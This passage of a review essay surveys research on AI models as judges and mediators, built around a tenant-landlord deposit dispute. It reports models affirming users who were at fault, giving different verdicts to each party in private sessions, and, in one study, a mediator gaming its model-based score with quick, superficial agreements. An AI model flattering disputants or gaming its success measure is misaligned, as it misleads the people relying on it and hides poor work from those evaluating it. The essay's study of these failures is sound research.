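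This is good evidence about these three models but weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, which are much larger and whose developers do not publish the intermediate copies. Yang and colleagues also note that larger models wrote many of the example answers used in fine-tuning. Those models had already gone through preference training, so the examples may indirectly reflect people's liking for agreement. A developer who wants an even-handed mediator should therefore check the example answers as well as the ratings, and could include examples in which the model politely tells a landlord that the tenant is right.

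### What agreement does to the person who hears it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often models affirm people and how that affirmation affects them. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to mean percentage points, since the paper labels its results for general advice questions with the difference from a human rate of 39%. The models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of 2,000 posts where the Reddit forum had judged the writer at fault. They also affirmed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

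Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which the forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI system that either affirmed them or did not. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows the estimated difference, in points, between people who received affirmation and people who received criticism.

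| Outcome | First experiment (804 people) | Second experiment (801) | Real conflicts (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people had their own memories to draw on. Even there, affirmation raised people's conviction by about 25% and made them about 10% less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The affirming replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

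The experiments had no group that received no advice, so they cannot separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of criticism. The researchers had considered using a neutral reply, but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. A facilitative mediator who says "I understand why the carpet upset you" and offers no view may therefore leave the landlord thinking that the mediator agrees about the $1,100.

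Participants often described the affirming systems as "objective" or "fair". According to Stanford's news report on the study (2026), people rated the affirming and critical systems as equally objective. In the second experiment, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement. A disputant may therefore be most at risk with a system that presents itself as a neutral mediator, and disclosing that it is an AI may not help.

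*Science* published an exchange about the study in July. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions the comparison with humans. Meng argues, in passages quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), that highly rated online comments may not resemble ordinary social life, where people flatter each other too. Meng also warns that less sycophantic systems might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues reply that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect the AI to play. They had used third parties with no stake in the conflict, and judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. They leave open whether close friends would have been as critical.

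Meng's objection has some force for a chatbot that someone treats as a friend, but little for a mediator, whose job is to be a third party with no stake in the dispute.

### Private sessions and parties who arrive coached

A private session closely resembles the experiments. One party describes the dispute in the first person while the other is absent, and the system replies to the one who is present. An AI mediator with a high both-cleared rate could assure the landlord that the carpet deduction was fair, then tell the tenant an hour later that it was not. Confidentiality would make the two parties less likely to compare what they were told. A human lawyer-mediator who knowingly did this would breach the ABA's rule against misleading a party about the strength of a case.

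Such reassurance can destroy a possible settlement. With hearing costs of $150 each, the tenant and landlord can settle only if their forecasts of the court's award are no more than $300 apart:

tenant's expected award − landlord's expected award ≤ combined costs of a hearing

Suppose the mediator convinces the landlord that the carpet charge will succeed. The landlord now expects to return only $700 and will pay at most $850. The tenant still expects $1,800 and will refuse anything under $1,650. Their forecasts are $1,100 apart, so there is no longer a settlement range, even though the mediator misled only one party.

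The swap results may overstate this danger, because the models had only one person's story each time. A mediator in its second private session has already heard from the other party and may have the documents. It could assess the carpet claim from the shared file before either session and keep to that assessment unless new evidence appeared. The service could then compare what the model told each party about the claim without revealing either conversation to the other side.

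No such comparison is possible when each party has consulted a separate chatbot before the mediation. It is reasonable to infer that people coached in this way will be harder to reconcile, because one short chat about a real conflict left people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. These studies did not test that inference, however. Cheng and colleagues measured what participants intended to do and what they wrote in a letter, but did not follow them into a negotiation with the other person. Chatbots built to prepare people for mediation could have the same effect if they affirm whatever a party says.

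A coached party may also present the chatbot's answer at the session as an independent opinion. The mediator can ask to see the question. If the landlord told the chatbot that the tenant had ruined a carpet, without mentioning that there was no photograph or bill, the answer is poor evidence that the landlord should keep the $1,100.

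## Whether a model's judgement follows the facts or the telling

Two people can describe the same dispute truthfully but very differently. For example, a landlord may send five tidy paragraphs and the tenant three angry lines. A model's view of the merits should change when someone adds or corrects a relevant fact or rule, but not when only the narration, names, order or format changes. One case of this is whether the verdict depends on who is asking, which the party-swap test checks.

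### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

In the deposit case, a dated photograph of the carpet in good condition should raise a model's estimate of what the landlord may keep. Learning that a local rule requires the tenant to disprove the damage should also raise it. The estimate should not change if the tenant is renamed from Maria to Mark, the landlord's statement is put first, "the tenant" replaces "I", or the verdict is requested as a single word. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) applies the same standard to legal AI, where a change should affect the result only if it bears on a condition that the law sets.

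As with the party-swap test, a model can be consistent and still wrong, so researchers need to test both halves of this requirement. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), seven models acting as judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered. But they reacted to only 31.9% of the edits that changed how strong or broad a claim was, and to 21% of the edits that removed a hedge. A model this insensitive could miss the difference between "the carpet may have been stained" and "the carpet was stained" in an inspection report.

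### The same quarrel told in another way

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether changing how a dispute is told changes a model's judgment. They used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum that sycophancy researchers also use, and had one model rewrite each post in 11 ways without altering the core conflict. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then made 129,156 judgments on the results.

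The models could choose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other person is at fault, all are at fault, no one is at fault (both people behaved acceptably but clashed), or there is too little information to say.

| What changed | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface detail | An added sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cue | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
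| Viewpoint | "The main person" in place of "I" | 24.3% |

The first figure is mostly noise. When the models were given the same unaltered post several times, they gave inconsistent verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. The viewpoint figure is well above that range. It combines results from a third-person version, which changed 27.3% of verdicts, and a first-person version without the forum's slang, which changed 21.3%.

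However, the viewpoint versions also replaced the forum's own verdict abbreviations with labels such as "not in the wrong". Since the format of a question can change verdicts by itself, some of the 24.3% probably comes from the labels rather than the narration.

Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were the least stable. "No one at fault" changed 54.0% of the time and "all at fault" 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for "narrator at fault" and 8.9% for "other at fault". (Another passage in the paper gives 30.2% for "no one at fault".) Some instability is natural in close cases, and rewriting changed a model's verdict most often on posts where the verdict already varied when the model was asked repeatedly. But 58% of the changes that followed a rewrite reversed whether the narrator was to blame.

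In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him, although the events he described were the same. Across all the posts, self-justification like this slightly increased the blame narrators received, so sounding sure does not always help a party.

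A mediator should therefore be wary of an even-handed verdict based on a single account. If a model calls the tenant and landlord equally at fault, another accurate account of the same facts might lead it to blame one of them.

The format of the question mattered about as much as the viewpoint. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured prompts on a sample of 1,200 posts and rewrites. One asked for the verdict before the explanation, another asked for the explanation first, and the third moved the instructions into the system prompt. On average, the verdicts from any two formats matched only 67.6% of the time. Models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

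When the models received the post alone, with no instruction to judge, they found the narrator at fault in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when they had to give a verdict first. The exact size of this drop is uncertain because another model sorted the free answers into the five verdicts, and it matched two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time. It was much more reliable at identifying whether an answer blamed the narrator. Similarly, a landlord who pastes the story of the carpet into a chatbot may get sympathy where a request for a verdict would have produced criticism.

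The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer studies cover only parts of this design. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) compared first-person and third-person accounts of similar ambiguous situations, 36 of each. The answers adopted the narrator's reading of events in 13 of the first-person cases and 7 of the third-person ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only six answers and could be due to chance.

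### The same misconduct by a man or a woman

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, varied only the narrator's gender, which should not matter in most disputes. They wrote 1,298 scenarios in which a narrator who had clearly behaved badly asked for an opinion. In one, the narrator had spent the money set aside to feed a couple's bees over the winter. Each scenario had two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

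All ten models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were harsher on men. In conflicts between partners, they put the full blame on male narrators about 23 percentage points more often than on female ones. The share of their text devoted to empathy was about 9 points higher when the narrator was a woman. The gap in full blame ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5, which blamed nearly everyone, to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. In public conflicts, such as those between colleagues, the gap averaged only about 6 points.

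The greater harm that men's violence tends to do cannot be the main explanation for the gap between partners, because the difference in full blame was about 19 points for minor violence and 21 for financial control. However, the couples were always a man and a woman, so the partner's gender changed along with the narrator's, and a model might have been reacting to a female victim as much as to a male wrongdoer. The public scenarios avoid this problem because they never stated the other person's gender, and the gap there was much smaller.

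Gemini 3 Pro did the scoring. When GPT-5.4 repeated it, the two agreed on the direction of the gap in 97.5% of comparisons. Human readers who did not know the narrator's gender also mostly agreed with the scores. The study measured tone and blame, not how much money a model would award. A model might tell both Mark and Maria that they owe $200 for the door, but lecture Mark and sympathize with Maria. Mark could still reasonably doubt that the model was impartial.

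Removing names and genders from both parties' statements is an obvious precaution. Rewriting the statements in the third person is itself a retelling and may change what the model concludes, but if a service rewrites both, neither party gains an advantage from being the one who says "I".

### When the wording of a question supplies the answer

A model that thinks the landlord should return the $1,100 for the carpet should answer no to "Should the landlord keep it?" and yes to "Should the landlord give it back?" *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used pairs like this to test ten models, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, on 20 moral dilemmas. Over 1.35 million trials, the models answered questions about whether they approved of or opposed a course of action.

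An inconsistent pair of answers can have several causes. The model may favour the word "no", the option printed last, or the act of rejecting a proposal, and an ordinary "no" combines all three. Huang separated the first two by also reversing the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared. Call the measured bias *d*, on a scale from −1 to 1 where negative values favour "no". Then:

pull of the word = (*d* with "yes" first + *d* with "no" first) ÷ 2

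pull of the position = (*d* with "yes" first − *d* with "no" first) ÷ 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, *d* was −0.91 with "yes" first, and the reported components imply about −0.49 with "no" first. The word "no" therefore accounted for −0.70 and the last position for −0.21. To isolate the third cause, a preference for accepting or rejecting proposals, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Sonnet 4.5 then showed almost no such preference, so its apparent negativity came mostly from favouring the word "no".

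GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. Its *d* was only −0.08, so it would have passed a test that just reversed the question. But the neutral labels revealed a bias of +0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the proposal. More reasoning reduced this to +0.22. With such a model, a landlord who asks about keeping the $1,100 has an advantage over one who asks about returning it.

These pulls were strongest when a model was nearly undecided and weakened when it had a firm view. So they are less likely to decide the original carpet claim, where the landlord has no evidence, than the version with an undated photograph. But the people running a service can't know in advance which disputes will be close for a model.

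Huang's remedy was to have the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model record it. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and 97.5% contained a clear decision. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva got vague, sympathetic replies from free text, but they did not ask for a decision as Huang did. A mediator's instructions can likewise ask what the evidence supports without requiring "yes" or "no".

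The wording of rules can also affect a verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that check content against a safety policy. Moving an exception to another place in the policy, without changing its meaning, altered verdicts by 6% to 9%. By analogy, a deposit rule that mentions ordinary wear and tear at the end could lead to a different result from one that begins with it.

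### Picking a side when the evidence is divided

A model forced to choose between two answers can't say that the evidence is mixed, but models sometimes pick a side even when they don't have to. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models factual claims with the evidence for and against them. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models read both parts and answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

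Xu then tested four newer models on 150 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting. The table shows how often each picked a side anyway, first with detailed instructions on when to answer "conflicting" and then with neutral instructions that only named and briefly explained the four answers.

| Model | Detailed instructions | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
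| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |

Two of the models could often recognise the conflict when asked about it directly. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked whether the evidence contained material support for both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Both could quote a passage supporting each side. This check was not reliable enough for the other two models. The models also picked a side on some claims for which the evidence was insufficient rather than conflicting.

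This is the opposite error to false balance. A model that made it in a dispute would announce that the tenant had ruined the carpet, or had not, when the documents left the matter open. Telling a mediator to be more decisive would make this worse. Telling it to be more cautious has a cost too. Xu had the models list the evidence on each side before deciding, and GPT-5.6 Terra then picked a side on 17 fewer of the conflicting claims. But it also wrongly called the evidence conflicting in 20% of the one-sided cases, up from 9%, which is false balance. The detailed instructions seem to have had a similar cost, because the models wrongly reported conflicts 2 to 15 percentage points less often under the neutral ones. (One passage in the paper describes this change as going the other way, but the reported rates fit this reading better.)

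The percentages depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable. Two reviewers checked 20 of the claims and found none where they both thought the conflict should stand. The difference between instructions is more reliable than any single percentage, because each instruction was tested with the same claims and labels.

A model that can't tell who damaged the carpet should answer "insufficient" without treating the two claims as equal, because the burden of proof still applies.

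### What the more articulate party can gain

These weaknesses matter more because they don't affect both parties equally. A company with a lawyer, or a tenant who writes for a living, can choose the order, the wording and the question to suit their side, and so do better without having a better case.

Appeals to sympathy may not be the most effective way to sway a model's judgement. *Judge AI* (2026) gave models a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to human judges, varying how sympathetic the defendant was. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the human judges and not the models. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) similarly found that emotional stories had little effect on eight models' decisions when they had a clear rule to apply, though the results were less clear in ambiguous cases. This is a good reason to give an AI mediator the deposit rules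 and not just ask it who behaved badly.

Skilled argument is harder to resist. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model configurations acted as judge. Each advocate argued for either side at random, so if only the merits counted, each should have won about half the time. To measure the departure from this, Suttle and Lillis calculated:

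persuadability = |first advocate's wins − second advocate's wins| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

The result is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. The average over all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won roughly 58% to 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

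Some of this is appropriate, because judges should respond to good arguments and experts disagreed on these cases. To test whether the models were responding to legal substance or to presentation, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. An advocate with the summary beat the same advocate without it in all eight comparisons, usually by a small margin, so substance helped but did not explain most of the gap. Two law graduates also compared the arguments. The model judges found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them lowest, so the models were apparently responding to something the graduates did not value.

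When the researchers swapped the order of the parties' arguments, the winner also changed in 11% to 58% of trials. The larger commercial models were the least affected, at 11% to 18%. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the most affected, even though it had seemed the hardest to persuade. It resisted strong advocates largely because it could not distinguish their arguments from weak ones. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) similarly found that reversing the order of two summaries changed which one a model preferred in 24% to 53% of pairs.

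The deposit dispute should be easier than these appeals, because the landlord either has a carpet bill or does not. Suttle and Lillis expected competent judges to answer easy questions correctly whatever the advocates said, but they did not test this. The danger is greater when the documents leave room for argument, as the undated photograph does. The company's lawyer might write a page on what it shows about the carpet's condition, while the tenant writes only "it was already old". A service could run the dispute twice at little cost, with the statements in opposite orders. If the verdict changed, the service would know that the order had decided it and could pass the carpet claim to a person. But this check would not correct for the lawyer's better argument, because the model would read it both times.

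## Experiments with AI mediators

A mediator has to talk to the people involved, decide when to speak and help them find a deal that both will accept, while a model that judges a written dispute only has to reach a verdict. Since 2024, researchers have tested models as mediators, with volunteers, students or other models playing the disputants. They have mostly counted a mediation as a success if the parties agreed or felt better afterwards, and they have rarely known which party had the better case.

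### Early tests on written disputes

In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 four-message disputes about matters such as undelivered parcels, noise and land. Team members and GPT-4o then each wrote what a mediator might say next. Evaluators who did not know who had written each message rated GPT-4o's as equal or better in 84% of the disputes. On separate ratings, including one for impartiality, its messages scored at least as well as the human ones in 80% to 96% of disputes.

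In one dispute, A asks B to delete a picture of A from social media, and B refuses and makes fun of A. The human mediator told B to delete it, saying that keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a picture they both found funny instead, and the evaluator preferred this. The suggestion might well have got the picture removed, but it treated removal as a favour to A, while the human mediator thought it was A's right. None of the ratings measured whether the human mediator was correct about the law. Tan and colleagues report that messages indicating fault tended to receive lower ratings, since finding fault may not be a mediator's job. That is a defensible view of facilitative mediation, but it means that a model could score well by never mentioning the merits of the dispute. The evaluators also had no training in mediation, and none were native English speakers,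 which may have made GPT-4o's fluent prose more impressive to them.

In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could identify when to intervene in role-played disputes between buyers and sellers. It was more likely to intervene when the disputants were frustrated or heading for an impasse. Their fuller account, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, reports that GPT-4 read 1,782 dialogues step by step and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.51 in dialogues that ended in an impasse and 3.16 in those that ended in agreement. When 106 people each compared an intervention by GPT-4 with one by a human novice, 71 preferred GPT-4's.

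The same researchers then placed human novices in 98 live disputes. The parties settled 81% of the time when the novice intervened and 77% when the novice stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the half of the dialogues where the novices' timing was closest to when GPT-4o would have intervened, 11% ended in an impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. But no model took part in these conversations, and novices whose timing was closer to GPT-4o's may have been better mediators in other ways too.

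### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, September 2026) reports an experiment in which a model took part. In the dispute, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller refuses a refund and says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to decide whether the buyer gets a full refund, a partial one or none, and whether each of them removes the review and apologises.

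The 164 participants all played the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. In earlier role-plays, talks had usually collapsed when a seller answered an angry buyer with anger. Many human buyers stayed calm, however, so using an AI buyer gave the mediators more to do. Of the sellers, 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had a novice human mediator and 59 had none. With the AI mediator, a small model rated after every message how much intervention was needed, and GPT-5 wrote to the parties if the rating was above seven. The human mediators were online workers with almost the same instructions. Disputants who walked away received no bonus, and neither did their human mediator.

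Each side's score depended on how it had divided 100 points among the issues beforehand:

points = sum over all issues of (weight of the issue × result on the issue)

The result for each issue is 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst, with 0.5 for a partial refund. The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund, 16 to removing the seller's review, 14 to keeping its own review and 13 to an apology. Sellers gave an average of 38.9 points to avoiding a refund, 30.3 to removing the buyer's review, 15.7 to keeping their own and 15.1 to an apology. The table applies the formula to three deals in which both reviews are removed and nobody apologises.

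| Deal | Buyer's points | Average seller's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 73.0 | 30.3 | 103.3 |
| Partial refund | 44.5 | 49.8 | 94.3 |
| No refund | 16.0 | 69.2 | 85.2 |

Hale and Gratch measured how much room each dispute had for joint gains by comparing the two lists of weights:

potential for joint gains = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

Cosine similarity is 1 when both sides divide their points the same way, so the potential is 0. If the seller put all 100 points on getting the buyer's review removed, the potential would be about 0.77. The buyer cares little about keeping that review and could trade it for the refund.

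The clearest result was that sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator spoke. GPT-4.1 estimated how much of each seller's message expressed anger, fear, sadness and other emotions, with the shares adding up to 1. The combined share of anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly after human mediators spoke, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the small model would have intervened. Joy and compassion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but the difference between the three conditions was not significant. In a sample of the messages, GPT-4.1's scores correlated moderately with human ratings for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03).

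Talks ended in an impasse in 47.3% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human mediator. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53), so it is not clear that calmer sellers settled more often.

The evidence on joint gains is also tentative. The AI mediators' advantage over human mediators in joint points was larger when the potential for joint gains was higher, but this interaction was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). It was significant for the seller's points alone (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the novice human mediators. Hale and Gratch think this difference may explain the gains, though their experiment can't confirm it.

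The scoring rewards satisfied preferences, regardless of who was right about the listing. The totals in the table would be the same, with full refunds scoring highest, whether the seller had advertised the wrong jersey or the buyer had not read the description. The mediator could not have found out who was right, because the role-play gives the two sides conflicting facts. According to Hale and colleagues, the buyer's instructions state that the order was for a Kobe Bryant jersey, while the seller believes that the listing never described it as one.

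The AI mediator asked the parties to substantiate their claims more often than the novices did. But it also suggested a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage. Whether the buyer should pay the postage depends on whether the jersey matched the listing. Mediators were told to watch for "unreasonable demands", defined as demands the other side could not possibly meet, which are different from demands without a basis.

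This is a sensible design for studying anger and trade-offs, but it can't show whether an AI mediator would treat a weak claim as equal to a strong one.

### Preparing one party before the talks

Many human mediators speak to each party alone before the first joint session. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built an AI system based on GPT-4o to hold these conversations. Separate modules guess the party's priorities, write messages, check them and summarise the conversation for a human mediator. They asked 38 students to imagine a disagreement with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. For eight to ten minutes, 20 students prepared with the AI and 18 with a professional human mediator. The students never negotiated with anyone.

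The study measured success by improvement in students' questionnaire answers. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone also rose in both groups. Neither group felt significantly more ready to understand their roommates.

The AI's messages affirmed the student almost twice as often as the human mediators' did (36.6% compared with 18.9%). Afterwards, students' ratings of how important the disputed issues were rose slightly in the AI group, by 0.20 points on average, and fell by 0.36 in the human group. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as a sign of entrenchment. The groups were small, but the direction of the change is consistent with the experiments in which affirmation made people more sure of themselves and less willing to repair a quarrel.

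The message-checking module had rejected only 2.6% of messages, partly because a single kind remark rarely looks excessive. For a second study with 22 students, the researchers told the system to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask what might go wrong. The module now rejected 22.2% of messages, and affirmation fell to 16.8%. Students' confidence in negotiating rose significantly, but the increase in trust, from 3.00 to 3.41, was no longer significant. The smaller rise or the small sample may explain this, and the researchers did not compare the two versions directly. A developer who judged the system by users' trust alone might have kept the more flattering version.

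A roommate who wants guests once a week has a preference, not a legal claim, so the AI had no merits to misjudge. If the AI used the first style to prepare the landlord in the deposit case, it could make the landlord more attached to the $1,100 for the carpet without asking to see a bill.

Smaller studies suggest why people find such systems neutral. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples often described a chatbot as a neutral facilitator and said it encouraged them to validate each other's feelings instead of focusing on who was right. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) gave 12 students a scripted disagreement and an AI mediator. The students valued its neutrality and found it easier to concede, but the more actively an AI guided or challenged a team, the more its neutrality came into question. A mediator that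 tells the landlord there is no evidence for the carpet claim may therefore seem less neutral than one that avoids the subject. *SpeakSoftly* (2026), a study of 18 couples, raises the concern that people may rely too much on a chatbot as a third party. Its system instead prompts partners as they write to each other.

### When models also play the parties

Researchers can easily run the same dispute many times with simulated disputants. *From Moderation to Mediation* combines real disputes with simulated replies. It took 737 hostile Reddit threads and asked twelve models to assess each quarrel and write a calming message. The models had to identify unfair claims, but the researchers had no independent record of which claims were unfair. Instead, other models drafted principles for a good response to each thread, people checked the principles, and a further model scored the responses against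 them. The twelve models' averages all fell between 7.81 and 8.41 out of 10, so the test hardly separated them. The Reddit users never saw the messages, so a model predicted how they would have replied. The researchers report that the predicted replies were less toxic after mediation but about as argumentative.

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested AI mediators in six simulated negotiations adapted from Harvard teaching materials, such as one between a drug company and a health insurer over a contract. A model scored how close the simulated parties were to agreement, partly by their tone and openness to compromise. Among the most stubborn parties, consensus rose by 10.65% with a mediator designed for social intelligence and by 7.01% with a generic one.

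Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, created 40 scenarios from real conflicts and kept only those that simulated parties had failed to resolve in three attempts without a mediator. They measured how much of the remaining disagreement a mediator removed, using consensus scores from 0 to 1:

consensus gain = (consensus with mediator − consensus without) ÷ (1 − consensus without) × 100

If the tenant and landlord reach a consensus of 0.4 on their own and 0.6 with a mediator, the gain is 33. The best of the eight models that Yun and colleagues tested averaged about that. They justify judging the process by saying that mediation "has no single correct answer". The deposit case has many acceptable answers, including $1,700 today or $1,800 in instalments, if the tenant knows what a court would probably order. But some answers are wrong, and the consensus score does not distinguish them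 from the acceptable ones.

The simulation of Chinese civil disputes by Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing settlements on their legal merits, because legal experts had listed the laws relevant to each case. In the standard version, all the parties accepted the deal in 82% of cases, but the mediator cited only 30% of the listed laws, or 36% when it could look up ten provisions. A settlement can still be fair if the mediator misses a law, but these results show that parties can easily agree without knowing the rules.

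Chen and colleagues also gave the parties different temperaments. When all the parties put the others' interests first, acceptance rose to 97%, consensus rose, and the estimated risk of a lawsuit fell from 24.0 to 16.8 on a 100-point scale. Satisfaction fell slightly, from 54.8 to 53.4. The researchers call this "surface-level consensus", in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. If a tenant gave in to avoid a quarrel, the mediator would score better on three of the four measures.

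*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 972 mediations from Chinese casebooks, with models again playing the parties. Its mediators choose from a list of strategies taken largely from official manuals. One strategy combines law with morality, for example by explaining that the regulations count an injury as work-related. Another, "strategic ambiguity", includes telling someone in a young couple's quarrel that there is "no need to dwell on who's right or wrong". This could be good advice for a couple, but in the deposit case it would spare the landlord from proving the carpet claim.

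Wei and colleagues used a model to judge whether each mediation had succeeded, and trained their own mediator partly on that model's scores. This stage of training raised the mediator's success rate from 77% to 91%. They also found that mediators sometimes exploited the scoring by reaching a quick, superficial agreement that left some claims unaddressed, which they call a "short-cut resolution".

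To detect this, they sorted each party's attitude into four stages, based on a theory of how people gradually change their behaviour, and calculated the average number of stages a party advanced. If the tenant advanced two stages and the landlord one, the score would be 1.5. Their trained mediator had the highest success rate but scored lower on this measure than the best untrained one (0.99 against 1.09). The measure can reveal that a deal left one party's attitude unchanged, but it would probably count a tenant who came to accept a bad deal as progress.

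### How a $1,000 settlement would score

The table compares what the main studies measured.

| Study | Disputing parties | What counted as success | Were the merits known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Invented, in writing | Blind ratings of messages | No |
| *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* | Human seller, AI buyer | Calmer messages, agreement, points | No, the two sides had conflicting facts |
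| Bergen and Kraus | One student, fictional roommates | Trust and confidence | No legal claims, only preferences |
| *From Moderation to Mediation* | Reddit users, then simulated replies | Principles, less hostile language | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated | Consensus, speed, rated social skill | No, parties were negotiating terms |
| Yun and colleagues | Simulated | Consensus, timing | No |
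| Chen and colleagues | Simulated | Acceptance, satisfaction, consensus, lawsuit risk | Partly, through experts' lists of laws |
| Wei and colleagues | Simulated | Completion, change in attitude | Relevant laws on file, but no score for a correct result |

Suppose an AI mediator proposes $1,000 in the original deposit case. The tenant, who doesn't know that the landlord has to prove the damage, accepts.

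Measured by agreement, this is a complete success. The points from the jersey experiment would not reveal a problem either. If money is the only issue, each side assigns all 100 points to it. A $1,000 settlement earns each side 50 points, and an $1,800 settlement earns the tenant 90 and the landlord 10. The total is 100 in both cases, and would still be 100 if the landlord kept everything.

A better mediator could even score worse. Suppose it explains the burden of proof, and the tenant then refuses anything below $1,650 while the landlord won't go above $1,000. The jersey scoring would give both sides zero points for this impasse, but the tenant can still sue and expect to end up with $1,650 after costs. A measure that gives every impasse a zero counts a sensible refusal as a failure, and a developer who trained a mediator on it would reward the mediator for not explaining the law.

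The parties' satisfaction would not reveal the error. A tenant who feared losing the whole deposit may be delighted with $1,000, and the landlord, who kept $800 without support, has even more reason to be pleased.

Perceived fairness has the same weakness, because each side appears to have given up $1,000. It may also partly reflect relief at reaching a deal, however fair the process was. In the 98 disputes with novice mediators, Hale and colleagues found that people who reached an agreement rated the process as fairer than people who did not, though perhaps fairer talks were also more likely to succeed.

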